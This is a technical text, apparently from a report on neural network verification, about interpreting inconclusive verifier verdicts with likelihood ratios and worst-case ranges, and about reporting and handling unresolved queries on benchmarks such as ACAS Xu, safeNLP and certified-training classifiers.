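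The two rates also depend on how developers trained the network. Training against an attack can leave counterexamples that this attack no longer finds, which would lower *a* and make a failed attack less reassuring. But safeNLP's developers trained their classifiers against a gradient attack inside the same kind of boxes that the queries cover, and SuperSimple's gradient attack still found a counterexample for all 662 unsafe queries. Those networks have only 30 inputs and one hidden layer of 128 units, so this result is weak evidence about larger ones.

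Training against relaxation bounds raises *p*, as an older result shows. For one digit classifier trained this way, an attack succeeded on 4.11 percent of 10,000 test images, counting images the classifier got wrong without any change. The relaxation could not rule out errors on 5.82 percent, including the images the attack broke, which left 171 undecided. In *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* (2019), Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake settled all 171 with an exact solver, which represents each unstable ReLU by a variable that must be 0 or 1. Of these, 27 were unsafe and 144 safe, which brought the unsafe share of all test images to 4.38 percent. The attack had found 94 percent of the unsafe images and the relaxation had proved 98.5 percent of the safe ones. This left 6 percent of the unsafe images and 1.5 percent of the safe ones undecided, a ratio of about 4.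 With both methods working very well, an unknown verdict raised the estimate of danger from 4 to 16 percent.

The way a network is written can also affect whether a verifier returns "unknown". ReluSplitter rewrites a network to have more unstable neurons, which makes properties harder to prove, but the new network computes the same function, so any property that was true remains true. On the ReluSplitter benchmark, which mixes original and rewritten networks, SuperSimple left 68 queries unanswered, and all 68 were safe.

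### Averages within a benchmark

The figure of 9.6 percent for ACAS Xu is itself an average over very different queries. The results list runs through the properties in order, so it can be split by property:

| Property | Queries | Unsafe | Left unanswered by SuperSimple | Unsafe among the unanswered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| φ1 | 45 | 0 | 45 | 0 |
| φ2 | 45 | 39 | 13 | 7 |
| φ3 | 45 | 3 | 17 | 0 |
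| φ4 | 45 | 3 | 13 | 0 |
| φ5 to φ10 | 6 | 2 | 6 | 2 |

On φ1, φ3 and φ4, SuperSimple left 75 queries unanswered, and all were safe. On φ2 it left 13 unanswered, and 7 of those were unsafe. An analyst who assigned all 94 queries a 9.6 percent chance of being unsafe would overestimate the danger for most of them and greatly underestimate it for φ2.

Even for φ2, an unknown verdict lowered the estimate of danger. The attack broke 32 of the 39 unsafe networks, leaving seven unknown, and the relaxation proved none of the six safe ones, so the likelihood ratio is 7/39, or 0.18. That lowers the unsafe share from 87 to 54 percent. Despite the low ratio, a query with an unknown verdict was still more likely unsafe than safe because the base rate was so high.

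An analyst should therefore split the queries by anything known in advance that affects the base rate or the two rates, such as the property, the network or the size of the region. The amount of data limits how finely the queries can be split. The last row of the table covers six properties with one query each, and a single query can't give a useful rate.

### A second unknown from a second tool

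If two verifiers both return "unknown", applying the formula a second time is valid only if the rates used in the second update come from queries that the first verifier failed to settle.

N2v, a Python verifier from Vanderbilt University, settled 118 of the 186 ACAS Xu queries, with 80 proofs and 38 counterexamples. It left 9 of the 47 unsafe queries and 59 of the 139 safe ones unsettled. These overall rates give an unknown verdict from n2v a likelihood ratio of (9/47)/(59/139) = 0.45. If n2v returned unknown after SuperSimple had also done so, applying that ratio would lower the estimate of danger from 9.6 to 4.6 percent.

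N2v proved all 54 properties that SuperSimple had proved, and 26 more. It also found counterexamples for three of the nine unsafe queries that SuperSimple had missed. Together, the two tools leave 65 queries unresolved, of which 59 are safe and 6 (9.2 percent) are unsafe. N2v resolved about a third of the safe queries and a third of the unsafe ones that SuperSimple had left, so its failure on the rest barely changed the estimate.

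Both tools tend to succeed on easy queries, which doesn't show how well either will do on hard ones. The more an analyst relies on a series of failed runs, the more important it is to measure the later tools on the queries the earlier tools couldn't resolve.

### Does the size of the proved bound predict the outcome?

The formula treats every unknown verdict from a tool alike, but a finished run also provides a proved bound *L*. Whether an *L* just below zero is a better sign than one far below zero depends on the relaxation gap, the distance from *L* up to the true worst margin. If *L* is −0.3, the property is false exactly when the gap is smaller than 0.3.

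An analyst who knows how large the gaps usually are can therefore learn something from the bound. For example, suppose a stronger tool computes the exact worst margin for a sample of queries on the same network, with regions of the same size, and the gaps are spread evenly between 0.2 and 0.6. Assume also that no worst margin was likelier than another beforehand. The bound then gives these estimates for a new query:

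- If *L* is −0.1, the query is probably safe, because every gap in the sample was larger than 0.1.
- If *L* is −0.3, a quarter of the gaps are small enough for a violation, so the chance that the query is unsafe is 25 percent.
- If *L* is −0.7, it is almost certainly unsafe, because no gap in the sample reached 0.7.

A failed attack then lowers these figures. With an attack success rate of 80 percent, the odds in the second case fall from 1:3 to 1:15, a probability of about 6 percent. That is probably too low, because a violation in this case can be at most 0.1 deep, and an attack is likely to miss shallow violations more often than deep ones. The analyst should therefore measure the attack's success rate on violations of that size.

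Without such a sample, the raw size of the shortfall is a poor guide to danger. Multiplying a network's output by ten makes the shortfall ten times larger without affecting safety. Extra layers can also increase the shortfall without making the property false, as happened with the networks that compute the maximum of several inputs.

The attack's best result, *U*, is another clue. If *L* is −0.3 and *U* is 0.1, 75 percent of the interval between them lies below zero, and this share stays the same when a developer rescales the output. The true margin is often much closer to *U* than to *L*, so the share should not be read as the probability of a violation. On the normally trained digit classifier that Salman and colleagues studied, the attack missed only 0.06 percent of images that the exact solver could break, while the triangle relaxation failed to verify 17 percent of images that the exact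 solver could verify. A *U* close to zero is therefore probably a better warning sign than a very low *L*.

The competition's results cannot be used to test any of this, because they include verdicts and running times but no bounds. Developers can test it by recording *L* and *U* for every query and checking whether, among the queries that a stronger tool later settles, the proportion that are unsafe rises as *L* or *U* falls.

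### Carrying the rates to a new system

An analyst may apply measured rates to a new query if it resembles the queries used to measure them. They must involve the same network or one with the same design and training, the same kind of property, regions of similar size, and the same tool with the same settings, machine and time limit. The safest way to meet these conditions is to draw a random sample of the system's own queries and run a much stronger verifier on it with plenty of time.

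Rates measured on one system can give badly wrong estimates for another. Using the likelihood ratio from ACAS Xu and the base rate from SoundnessBench, the formula estimates that 50 percent of SoundnessBench's unknown queries are unsafe, but 94 percent of the unknown queries that have been settled are unsafe. The same calculation for safeNLP gives 33 percent, but the true share is zero.

Borrowed rates can be checked without a stronger verifier. If a tool proves *V* queries and falsifies *F*, and the borrowed rates are *p* for proving safe queries and *a* for falsifying unsafe ones, then *V*/*p* estimates the number of safe queries and *F*/*a* the number of unsafe ones. The two estimates should add up to roughly the total. The ACAS Xu rates give 414 + 819 = 1,233 queries for safeNLP, which has 1,080, and 28 for SoundnessBench, which has 60, so they fit neither benchmark. A match would not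 prove that the rates fit, since an error in one rate can cancel an error in the other.

The attack success rate is harder to measure, because it requires unsafe queries and a good system has few. LinearizeNN has one unsafe query, and SuperSimple's success on it is consistent with almost any long-run success rate. To show with 95 percent confidence that an attack misses fewer than 5 percent of unsafe queries, a developer needs at least 59 unsafe queries, and the attack must succeed on all of them. Enlarging the input regions would produce more unsafe queries on the same network, but their violations would tend to be deeper and easier to find, so the measured rate would overstate the rate on the original regions.

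A low probability per query is much less reassuring if an adversary looks for the unresolved regions. Suppose 100 queries are unresolved and each has a 2 percent chance of being unsafe. If these chances are independent, the probability that at least one region contains a violation is 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or 87 percent. A violation in one of those regions may matter very little if inputs arrive by chance, but an attacker needs only one. An attacker can also search for longer than the developer did and with other methods, so the developer's failed attack is weaker evidence of what the attacker will find. Someone able to tamper with the training could also hide counterexamples as SoundnessBench does, which would reduce *a* to zero for the standard attacks.

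### Queries that no tool has settled

No one can measure what share of the 117 queries still open in the first table are unsafe, and the settled queries need not resemble them. On the CORA benchmark, whose proposers set a short time limit for each query, SuperSimple left 33 queries unanswered. Other tools settled five of these and found one unsafe. The unsafe share is therefore 20 percent among those five, but it could be anywhere from 3 to 88 percent among all 33, depending on the 28 that remain open.

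The settled queries in the certified-training benchmark can mislead, because any rate measured on the benchmark gives far too much weight to the hardest cases. Kaulen drew its 60 queries from the earlier run of α,β-CROWN on 60,000, grouping them by how long the tool had taken. Eighteen of the 60, or 30 percent, had timed out after 1,000 seconds, compared with only 5 percent of the original queries.

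The results list does not label the groups, but the running times suggest that it keeps them in order. If it does, 15 of the 18 earlier timeouts are still open, and the three that competition tools settled are all unsafe. SuperSimple's attack found counterexamples for two of those three, in 10 and 31 seconds, although α,β-CROWN had earlier spent 1,000 seconds on each query without settling it.

The other 15 could still be safe. A lucky attack can settle an unsafe query in seconds, while a proof for any of these networks might take hours. Among the hardest queries, the unsafe ones can therefore be settled first, in which case the first few results overstate the danger. On easier queries, early results can understate it, because quick proofs settle the safe ones first.

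The same list contains six open queries that α,β-CROWN had apparently settled in 100 to 1,000 seconds while Kaulen was choosing the benchmark. The competition allowed an average of 360 seconds per query. Those six are open only because the tools had less time, and rerunning them with more time would give better evidence of their safety than any estimate from the other queries.

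## Reporting results when some queries are unresolved

Developers often have to publish results while some queries are still unresolved. They can state exactly how much they know by giving a range instead of a single figure. If they ask *N* queries and their tools verify *V* of them and falsify *F*, then

*V*/*N* ≤ share of properties that are true ≤ 1 − *F*/*N*.

The lower end counts every unresolved query as unsafe, and the upper end counts every one as safe. The width of the range is the unresolved share. If the tools' answers are correct, the true share of safe queries lies within the range.

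We can check this rule against SuperSimple's results, because stronger tools settled nearly all of the queries SuperSimple left open. The table applies the rule to three benchmarks from Ladner and colleagues.

| Benchmark | Range from SuperSimple's answers | Share true among the queries it settled | Share true according to all tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| safeNLP | 14.9 to 38.7% | 19.6% | 38.7% |
| ACAS Xu | 29.0 to 79.6% | 58.7% | 74.7% |
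| SoundnessBench | 18.3 to 100% | 100% | 23.3 to 25.0% |

The range contains the true share in every case, but on SoundnessBench it is too wide to be much use. The single figures in the third column, which leave out the unresolved queries, are all far from the true share.

### Worst-case bounds for missing answers

Survey statisticians have the same problem when some people do not reply. Imbens and Manski (2004), in *Confidence Intervals for Partially Identified Parameters*, write the unknown average as

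θ = *p*μ + (1 − *p*)λ,

where *p* is the share of people who answer, μ is the average among them and λ is the average among everyone else. If answers lie between 0 and 1 and nothing is known about λ, then θ can be anything from *p*μ to *p*μ + 1 − *p*. For a verifier, *p* is the share of queries it settles and μ is the share of those whose property is true. The two ends are then *V*/*N* and 1 − *F*/*N*.

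According to *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023), the statistician William Cochran used such worst-case bounds for surveys in 1953 but gave them up because they were often very conservative. The economist Charles Manski later applied them to causal questions and many other problems. His *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026) criticises the alternative of reporting exact figures that rest on unsupported assumptions, which he calls "incredible certitude".

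A developer who drops unresolved queries assumes that the unresolved properties are true as often as the settled ones. The reported figure is then μ instead of θ, an error of (1 − *p*)(μ − λ), which is zero only if μ = λ. There is little reason to expect this, because the unresolved queries tend to be the harder ones. Tools tend to be quick at proving properties that hold by a large margin and at finding large violations, so borderline cases are more likely to stay unresolved.

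*Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026), a paper on finding the parts of a network responsible for its behaviour, gives robustness figures only for batches of inputs that the verifier settled within 45 seconds. It also reports timeout rates of 1 to 1.6 percent on three image datasets and 5 percent on an aircraft-taxiing network, so readers can calculate the possible range for all batches. For example, if 90 percent of the settled batches were robust and 5 percent of all batches timed out, between 85.5 and 90.5 percent of all batches would be robust.

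### Two networks with overlapping ranges

The omission matters more when timeouts are common. For example, when Kaulen ran α,β-CROWN on six image classifiers, 2,994 of 60,000 queries timed out after 1,000 seconds. The table gives the results for each network as percentages of 10,000 test images. Perturbation sizes are on a brightness scale from 0 to 1. The wide networks have as many layers as the standard ones but more units in each layer.

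| Images and perturbation size | Network | Certified accuracy | Timeouts | Range for the robust share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Standard | 66.04 | 6.58 | 66.04 to 72.62 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Wide | 60.28 | 14.33 | 60.28 to 74.61 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Standard | 35.49 | 1.34 | 35.49 to 36.83 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Wide | 34.60 | 1.32 | 34.60 to 35.92 |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Standard | 27.81 | 2.36 | 27.81 to 30.17 |
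| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Wide | 28.35 | 4.01 | 28.35 to 32.36 |

At 2/255, the standard CIFAR-10 network's certified accuracy is almost six points higher than the wide one's. If timeouts are counted as robust, the wide network is two points ahead, and if they are excluded, the two are nearly equal, at 70.7 and 70.4 percent. The data therefore do not show which network is more robust. If the same share of timeouts were robust on both, the wide network would be ahead whenever that share exceeded 74 percent. The ranges also overlap in the other two pairs.

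The upper ends are percentages of all 10,000 images, including those the network misclassifies without perturbation, and they depend on how Kaulen counted the timeouts. The calculation assumes that no misclassified image is among the timeouts and that α,β-CROWN falsified every query that it neither proved nor timed out on. Ladner and colleagues do not say how misclassified images entered the counts. But Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, define robustness as keeping the correct label. Under that definition, a misclassified image is its own counterexample, so a verifier can falsify the query immediately. If the runs tested whether the network kept its original, wrong answer, some timeouts could belong to misclassified images, in which case the upper ends would be too high.

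The time limit also affects the comparison. Kaulen and colleagues warn that a short limit may favour smaller networks. On CIFAR-10, however, they found that cutting the limit from 1,000 to 100 seconds did not change which training settings gave the best trade-offs between ordinary and certified accuracy. For one training method, the shorter limit reduced total verification time from 1,311 hours to 208. This supports using short limits to rank networks by certified accuracy, but it does not show that the ranking matches their true robustness, since many queries may remain unresolved at both limits.

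A weaker verifier can even reverse the ranking of two networks. Kaulen and colleagues retrained two published CIFAR-10 networks, one using interval bounds and the other using a mixture of interval bounds and attacks. At a perturbation radius of 2/255, CROWN certified 53.21 percent of images for the interval-trained network and 50.09 percent for the mixed-training network. Attacks showed that at most 57.50 percent of images could be robust for the first network and at most 68.76 percent for the second. A complete verifier certified 63.24 percent for the originally published version of the mixed-training network, which is above the 57.50 percent limit for the interval-trained one.

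Certified accuracy can therefore rise because a network is more robust or because it is easier to verify. In *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026) train a network to imitate the output scores of a second network that resists attacks. They report up to 5.40 points more certified accuracy than when the first network imitates the second's internal features. The upper end of the range helps show how much of such a gain could come from easier verification.

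*Microeconometrics with Partial Identification* (2020) recommends adding assumptions step by step and reporting how much each one narrows the range. For the two CIFAR-10 networks at 2/255, assuming that timed-out images are robust no more often than settled ones lowers the upper ends to 70.69 and 70.36 percent, but the ranges still overlap. This assumption needs evidence. An estimate based on measured proof and attack rates also rests on assumptions, so it should accompany the worst-case range rather than replace it.

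### Adding sampling error

The test images are only a sample of the photographs a network might meet. If the sample is random, an end of the range with value *q* has a standard error of √(*q*(1 − *q*)/*N*). With *L* = *V*/*N* and *U* = 1 − *F*/*N*, Imbens and Manski's interval runs from

*L* − *C*√(*L*(1 − *L*)/*N*)  to  *U* + *C*√(*U*(1 − *U*)/*N*).

For 95 percent confidence, *C* solves

Φ(*C* + (*U* − *L*)/*s*) − Φ(−*C*) = 0.95,

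where *s* is the larger of the two standard errors and Φ(*z*) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below *z*. Without unresolved queries, *C* has the familiar value of 1.96. It falls to 1.68 when the range is one standard error wide and approaches 1.645 as the range widens. The reason is that the true share can be close to only one end of a wide range, so sampling error can push it out of the interval on only one side.

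With 10,000 images, the standard errors for the two CIFAR-10 networks at 2/255 are between 0.4 and 0.5 points, and both ranges are wide enough to use 1.645:

| Network | Range in the sample | With sampling error |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 66.04 to 72.62% | 65.3 to 73.4% |
| Wide | 60.28 to 74.61% | 59.5 to 75.3% |

These intervals contain the true share with about 95 percent confidence. To contain the entire worst-case range with the same confidence, an interval needs a standard error multiplier of 1.96, which gives 65.1 to 73.5 percent for the standard network. A safety case that relies only on the lower end can state with 95 percent confidence that at least 65.3 percent of such images are robust.

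Manski distinguishes statistical imprecision from identification problems, which remain no matter how large the sample is. A million test images would make the sampling error ten times smaller, but if the timeout rate stayed the same, the wide network's range would still span more than 14 points. Sampling error also matters when the sample is small. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026) checks 100 inputs per network, which would give a network like the standard one a sampling error of about 8 points at the lower end of its range.

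The formula fails when the tools verify every query, because it then gives a standard error of zero. If 10,000 random queries are all verified, an exact calculation gives an upper bound of 0.03 percent on the unsafe share, at 95 percent confidence.

The formula also assumes that the developer did not use the test images to choose the network. Kaulen and colleagues tuned their training settings on the test set, as is common, then repeated the tuning on separate images. The repeated runs gave worse trade-offs in almost every case, so the usual figures overstate performance on new images. Training with the same settings from different random starting points also changed the results, with a standard deviation of up to 0.5 points. That variation matters for claims about a training method, but a safety case for one finished network needs to consider it only if the developer plans to retrain.

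### What the percentage is a percentage of

Leaving out misclassified images raises certified accuracy without any change to the network. König (2025) notes in *Automated machine learning for neural network verification* that the image benchmarks in the 2022 competition excluded them. The standard CIFAR-10 network's range at 2/255 can correctly be reported as 66.04 to 72.62 percent of all images or as 79.1 to 86.9 percent of correctly classified images.

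For a control system, the choice is between shares of queries, of input volume and of operating time. In an invented example, a developer divides all the states a system can meet into 10,000 boxes of equal size and asks one query about each:

| | Verified | Falsified | Unresolved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boxes | 9,600 | 30 | 370 |
| Share of queries and of volume | 96% | 0.3% | 3.7% |
| Share of operating time | 99.59% | 0.01% | 0.4% |

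Counted by queries, between 96 and 99.7 percent of the properties are true. A developer can change this range without learning anything new by splitting each verified box into ten. All ten pieces are also verified, so the unresolved share of queries falls from 3.7 to 0.38 percent. Splitting boxes does not change the unresolved share of volume, but measuring by volume gives a state that the system meets once a year as much weight as one it meets every minute.

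Operating time is closer to what a safety case needs. In 10,000 hours, the system spends about 40 hours in unresolved boxes and 1 hour in falsified ones. A falsified box contains at least one violation, but the network may behave correctly almost everywhere else in it. The unsafe share of operating time could therefore be anywhere from almost zero to 0.41 percent. Operating time still doesn't measure harm, since one second of wrong advice may cause a collision.

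The developer has to estimate the time shares from records or simulations, which adds another source of error. If the system moves to a new airport or a new group of users, the 0.4 percent may change even though every verdict stays the same. The figure is irrelevant if an attacker can choose the inputs.

### Measuring the unsafe share directly

Some methods estimate how much of a region is unsafe instead of only checking whether it contains a violation. One approach approximates the *preimage* of the unsafe outputs, which is the set of inputs that produce them. An ordinary relaxation already contains some of this information.

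For the earlier network that computes the maximum of two inputs, the triangle relaxation proves that the output is at most (*x*₁ + *x*₂ + 1)/2. With an output limit of 1.2, the verdict for the square as a whole is "unknown", but this bound proves the property wherever *x*₁ + *x*₂ ≤ 1.4, which is 82 percent of the square.

With a limit of 0.9, the same inequality proves that 32 percent of the square is safe. The relaxation's lower lines prove that the output is at least *x*₁ and at least *x*₂, so the 19 percent of the square with a coordinate above 0.9 is unsafe. The remaining 49 percent is undecided. If the verifier splits the square into four equal squares and bounds each separately, the proved safe share rises to 69.5 percent and the undecided share falls to 11.5 percent. The unsafe share must then lie between 19 and 30.5 percent, and its true value is 19 percent. This range is certain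 if the relaxation is sound, and the calculation also shows where the undecided inputs are.

Exact counting must classify every input. This is at least as hard as ordinary verification, because finding zero violating inputs would prove the property. Marzari's 2026 doctoral thesis, *Advanced Neural Networks Verification for Safe and Explainable Intelligent Systems*, therefore develops approximate counting as well as an exact algorithm. It also covers methods for listing safe regions and learning compact descriptions of preimages, both with probabilistic guarantees.

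Random sampling gives the simplest guarantee of this kind. Suppose a developer tests *n* independent random inputs and finds no violation. If the unsafe share were more than ε, the probability of finding no violation would be less than (1 − ε)ⁿ. With 4,603 samples and ε = 0.1 percent, that probability is below 1 percent, so the developer can claim with 99 percent confidence that at most 0.1 percent of inputs are unsafe. The number of samples required does not depend on the size of the network or the number of possible inputs.

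In the invented example, the developer could draw 4,603 states at random from the time the system spends in unresolved boxes. If none is a violation, then, again with 99 percent confidence, at most 0.1 percent of that time is unsafe, or 0.0004 percent of all operating time. Adding the falsified boxes gives an upper limit of 0.0104 percent, about a fortieth of the earlier 0.41 percent. The new limit holds only for the operating conditions the developer sampled. The unresolved boxes could also still contain small unsafe regions, like the hidden counterexamples in SoundnessBench.

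The same calculation applies to the lowest margin in the sample. With 4,603 samples, the developer can be 99 percent confident that at most 0.1 percent of inputs have a margin below the lowest in the sample. Marzari extends a guarantee of this type, from the statistician Samuel Wilks, to linear relaxations. The method uses sampling to narrow the ranges of values inside the network. Since a sample can miss extreme values, the final bound holds only with a stated probability.

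| Method | What it measures | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Exact counting | The unsafe share | Certain |
| Preimage bounds from a sound relaxation | Regions proved safe or unsafe | Certain, with some inputs undecided |
| Approximate counting | An estimate or limit for the unsafe share | Holds with a stated confidence |
| Listing safe regions by sampling | Boxes in which at least a stated share of inputs is safe | Holds with a stated confidence |
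| Random sampling | An upper limit on the unsafe share | Holds with a stated confidence, for the sampled conditions |

Some tools, such as n2v, offer both proofs and probabilistic verification. If the developer adds the two kinds of result together, the lower end of the range is no longer proved.

### A reporting template

Readers can check a range, or compare it with another, only if they know how the developer produced it, including the cause of each unknown. In *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025), more than half of the inconclusive verdicts took nearly the full 900 seconds allowed. Almost a third took only seconds, because many of the verifiers rejected the query.

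Knowing why results are missing can also justify a narrower range. *Using Missing Types to Improve Partial Identification* (2016), which estimates how common HIV is in Malawi, separates out test results that are missing for reasons unrelated to infection, such as careless data collection. For a verifier, a power cut might be a similar reason. Suppose that of 1,000 queries, the tools verify 800 and falsify 100, and a power cut stops 60 of the other 100. If the power cut struck at random, the developer can leave those 60 out, and the range narrows from 80–90 percent to 85.1–89.4 percent. The developer could not leave out queries that ran out of memory, because harder queries tend to need more memory. Unlike a survey team, the developer can also run the 60 queries again.

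The choice of tools can change both ends of the range. On 2,500 queries about digit classifiers with ReLU units, König found that at least one of three GPU-based tools settled 2,308, but all three settled only 948. A developer with several sound tools should therefore combine their answers. König used default settings, as most practitioners would, whereas competition teams tune their tools to the benchmarks. α,β-CROWN's developers keep a separate version for reproducing their competition results, so a tool's name alone does not identify the version and settings used.

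A verifier's start-up time can use up much of a short time limit. In the 2026 competition, start-up time ranged from 0.9 seconds for nnenum to 10.9 seconds for ACT, and the organisers adjusted the time limits to allow for it. Without that adjustment, ACT would have lost more than half of the 20 seconds allowed for each safeNLP query.

Developers should also say whether they fixed the time limits and the list of queries in advance. Extending a time limit later does not make a range wrong, because a sound tool can only narrow the range with more time. But it makes a comparison between networks unfair if only one gets the extra time. Removing difficult queries or shrinking their regions after seeing the results is worse, because the range then no longer describes the original set of queries.

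The template below includes an example based on Ladner and colleagues' description of the wide CIFAR-10 network at 2/255. The proved bounds let readers recalculate the verified share for a more lenient requirement without rerunning the verifier.

| Item | What to record | Wide CIFAR-10 network |
|---|---|---|
| Range | Verified share to one minus falsified share, with and without sampling error | 60.28 to 74.61%; 59.5 to 75.3% with sampling error |
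| Unit | Queries, volume or operating time, and what the total includes | Test images, including misclassified ones |
| Cause of each unknown | Loose bound, timeout, lack of memory, unsupported operation or crash | 1,433 timeouts |
| Proved bound | The bound for every query, with the lowest margin any attack found | Not stated |
| Tools and versions | Exact version, settings and hardware | α,β-CROWN in its standard configuration; version and hardware not stated |
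| Time limit | Seconds per query, and whether start-up counts | 1,000 seconds; treatment of start-up not stated |
| Attack | Method, number of starting points and steps | Not stated |
| Choice of queries | Source, selection method and exclusions | All 10,000 test images |
| Fixed in advance | Whether the limits and queries changed after the first results | Not stated |

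## What to do with the unresolved regions

After reporting its unresolved queries, a team still has to decide what to do about them. It can search for longer, change the network, change the property being verified, keep the network out of the unresolved regions or accept the remaining risk. Teams would normally try these in that order, because searching for longer is easier than retraining a network, giving up part of a safety claim or building a second controller.

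| Option | Main cost | Evidence it produces | Sign that it is failing |
|---|---|---|---|
| More search | Computing time | Proofs and counterexamples | Each longer run settles fewer queries |
| A different network | Accuracy, and all earlier proofs | New verdicts on every query | Fewer unknowns, but more errors |
| A different question | Part of the original claim | A proof of a narrower or weaker claim | The verifier's results decide the new limits |
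| Keeping the network out | Lost operation or a second controller | Proofs about the switch and the fallback | The fallback runs most of the time |
| Accepting the risk | Possible harm | Limits on exposure and severity | The system enters the regions more often than expected |

### More search

Branch and bound would settle every query given unlimited time, but how many it settles in an hour depends on what it splits. Splitting the input region works well when the network has few inputs. Halving each of the five ACAS Xu inputs gives 32 boxes, whereas halving each of the 3,072 pixel values in a small colour photograph gives 2³⁰⁷² boxes. PyRAT therefore splits inputs on small problems and ReLU units on larger networks, and CORA splits both.

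Input splitting also helps a safety case when the run times out. If the tool saves its finished pieces, each one is still a box in which the property holds, so the unresolved region is smaller than before. The unfinished boxes are good places to attack, since the same number of starting points covers a small box more densely. Pieces defined by ReLU units are harder to use later because their shape in the input space can be complicated.

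Verifiers can reuse what they learn from one piece in others. Suppose a verifier proves the property for the case in which units 1 and 2 are on and unit 3 is off, and the proof never used the condition on unit 2. Let δ be 1 for a unit that is on and 0 for one that is off. No counterexample can then have unit 1 on and unit 3 off, so the verifier can add the cutting plane

δ₁ + (1 − δ₃) ≤ 1

to every remaining piece, including those in which unit 2 is off. α,β-CROWN infers cutting planes from finished pieces, and NeuralSAT learns similar constraints with a technique from solvers for logic puzzles.

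A second tool may settle queries that the first could not. König ran eight complete verifiers from around 2022 on 79 image classifiers. The table shows how many queries were settled by at least one of the five CPU tools or one of the three GPU tools. Not every tool supported every kind of network.

| Images and activation function | Queries | Settled by a CPU tool | Settled by a GPU tool |
|---|---|---|---|
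| Digits, ReLU | 2,500 | 1,913 | 2,308 |
| Digits, tanh | 600 | 556 | 319 |
| Digits, sigmoid | 600 | 581 | 307 |
| CIFAR-10, ReLU | 2,500 | 972 | 2,364 |
| CIFAR-10, tanh | 600 | 0 | 497 |
| CIFAR-10, sigmoid | 600 | 0 | 547 |

VeriNet, a CPU tool, settled far more queries than two GPU tools together on the digit classifiers with tanh units, but it settled none on the photographs. The CPU tools also differed greatly from one another, since only 42 of the 1,913 digit queries in the first row were settled by all five.

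Other tools add less to the results of the best 2026 tools. On the certified-training benchmark, α,β-CROWN settled 38 of 60 queries, and all the other tools together settled one more. On CIFAR-100, it settled 160 and the others added two. Before running a second tool on every unresolved query, a team can try it on 50 chosen at random. If it settles none, the team can be 95 percent confident that it would settle less than 6 percent of the rest under the same time limit.

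Building another verifier has also become easier. A two-person team at Stony Brook University built Vibecheck, which came second in the 2026 competition, in two months using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. According to Ladner and colleagues, it settled 3,108 of 3,373 queries, against 3,164 for the winner, and the organisers found no incorrect results. The same laboratory's older tool, nnenum, settled 1,378, although it ran without a GPU and entered fewer benchmarks. A team whose verifier doesn't support some operation might now reasonably use an agent to write the missing part, but it would have to test the new code for soundness as thoroughly as it would any other verifier.

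### When to stop searching

Runs that time out use the most computing time and leave their queries unresolved. The 2,994 certified-training timeouts alone took 832 hours. Kaulen, König and Hoos therefore developed a method in 2025 that predicts during a run whether branch and bound will finish in time, and stops the run if not. A wrong prediction can stop a query that more time would have resolved, but it cannot produce a false proof. Teams should record these early stops separately from timeouts, because the query did not run to its time limit.

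A team also needs a rule for ending the search as a whole, and should write it down before the first run. Otherwise it may be tempted to stop the attacks while they have found nothing and let only the proofs continue. One workable rule has four steps:

1. Give each unresolved query a short run, with fixed shares of the time for proofs and attacks.
2. Double the time for the queries that remain.
3. After each round, divide the computing time by the number of queries settled.
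4. Stop when settling another query would cost more than dealing with it in some other way.

Suppose a team applies this rule to the 370 unresolved boxes in the earlier invented example, with these results:

| Time per query | Queries tried | Settled | Total time, at most | Time per settled query |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 s | 370 | 150 | 10.3 hours | 4 minutes |
| 200 s | 220 | 60 | 12.2 hours | 12 minutes |
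| 400 s | 160 | 20 | 17.8 hours | 53 minutes |
| 800 s | 140 | 6 | 31.1 hours | 5.2 hours |

The next round would take up to 60 hours and, if the trend continues, settle one or two boxes. Whether that is worth the money depends on the alternative. If the system will have a fallback controller anyway, having it cover two more boxes makes almost no difference, and the team should stop. If there is no fallback and the system spends much of its time in those two boxes, even a week of computing may be worth paying for. The team can also make exceptions for queries on which an attack nearly succeeded, since those are the most likely to be false.

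### A different network

Retraining can help if most of the unknown verdicts come from loose bounds. The six classifiers in the certified-training benchmark learned by minimising a weighted sum,

(1 − *w*) × error on attacked images + *w* × worst error that interval bounds allow.

A larger weight *w* makes the network easier to verify but usually less accurate. The standard CIFAR-10 network trained for perturbations of 2/255 classifies about 83.5 percent of unperturbed images correctly, whereas ordinary training achieves well over 90 percent.

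The corresponding network for 8/255 left far fewer images unresolved in the earlier comparison, but it can be both correct and robust on at most 37 percent of them all. A low unresolved share is therefore a poor goal by itself. A classifier that labels every image "cat" leaves none unresolved but classifies only about a tenth of CIFAR-10 correctly.

Before retraining, a team can try removing redundant units without changing what the network computes. This is the reverse of what ReluSplitter does, and it may turn some unknown verdicts into proofs.

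Retraining invalidates every earlier verdict because the proofs apply only to the old weights. In the invented example, if the developer retrained the network to improve the 400 unresolved boxes, they would have to verify the 9,600 settled ones again, and some of those might no longer pass.

### A different question

The original property may be stronger than safety requires. *Compositional Verification for Autonomous Systems with Deep Learning Components* (2018) describes a search for regions in which an ACAS Xu network always gives the same advisory. Of the 177 regions found, the verifier ruled out every other advisory in 125 and only particular ones in the remaining 52. Such a partial result can be enough. If the correct advisory is a strong right turn, a proof that the network never advises a left turn excludes the most dangerous error, even if it might still advise a weak right turn.

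When the output is a physical quantity, such as the steering angle in the earlier example, the team can compare the proved bound with what the machinery tolerates. Raising the limit on this basis is legitimate if the engineers could have derived the new limit without seeing the bound. If they raise it from 1.2 to 1.5 only because the verifier proved a bound of 1.5, the proof is valid, but nobody has shown that 1.5 is safe.

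A team can get more proofs by reducing the perturbation size from 8/255 to 2/255. If camera noise never exceeds 2/255, the original region was too large and the reduction corrects it. If noise can reach 8/255, the excluded inputs are still unresolved, and the team has to list them or prevent the system from encountering them.

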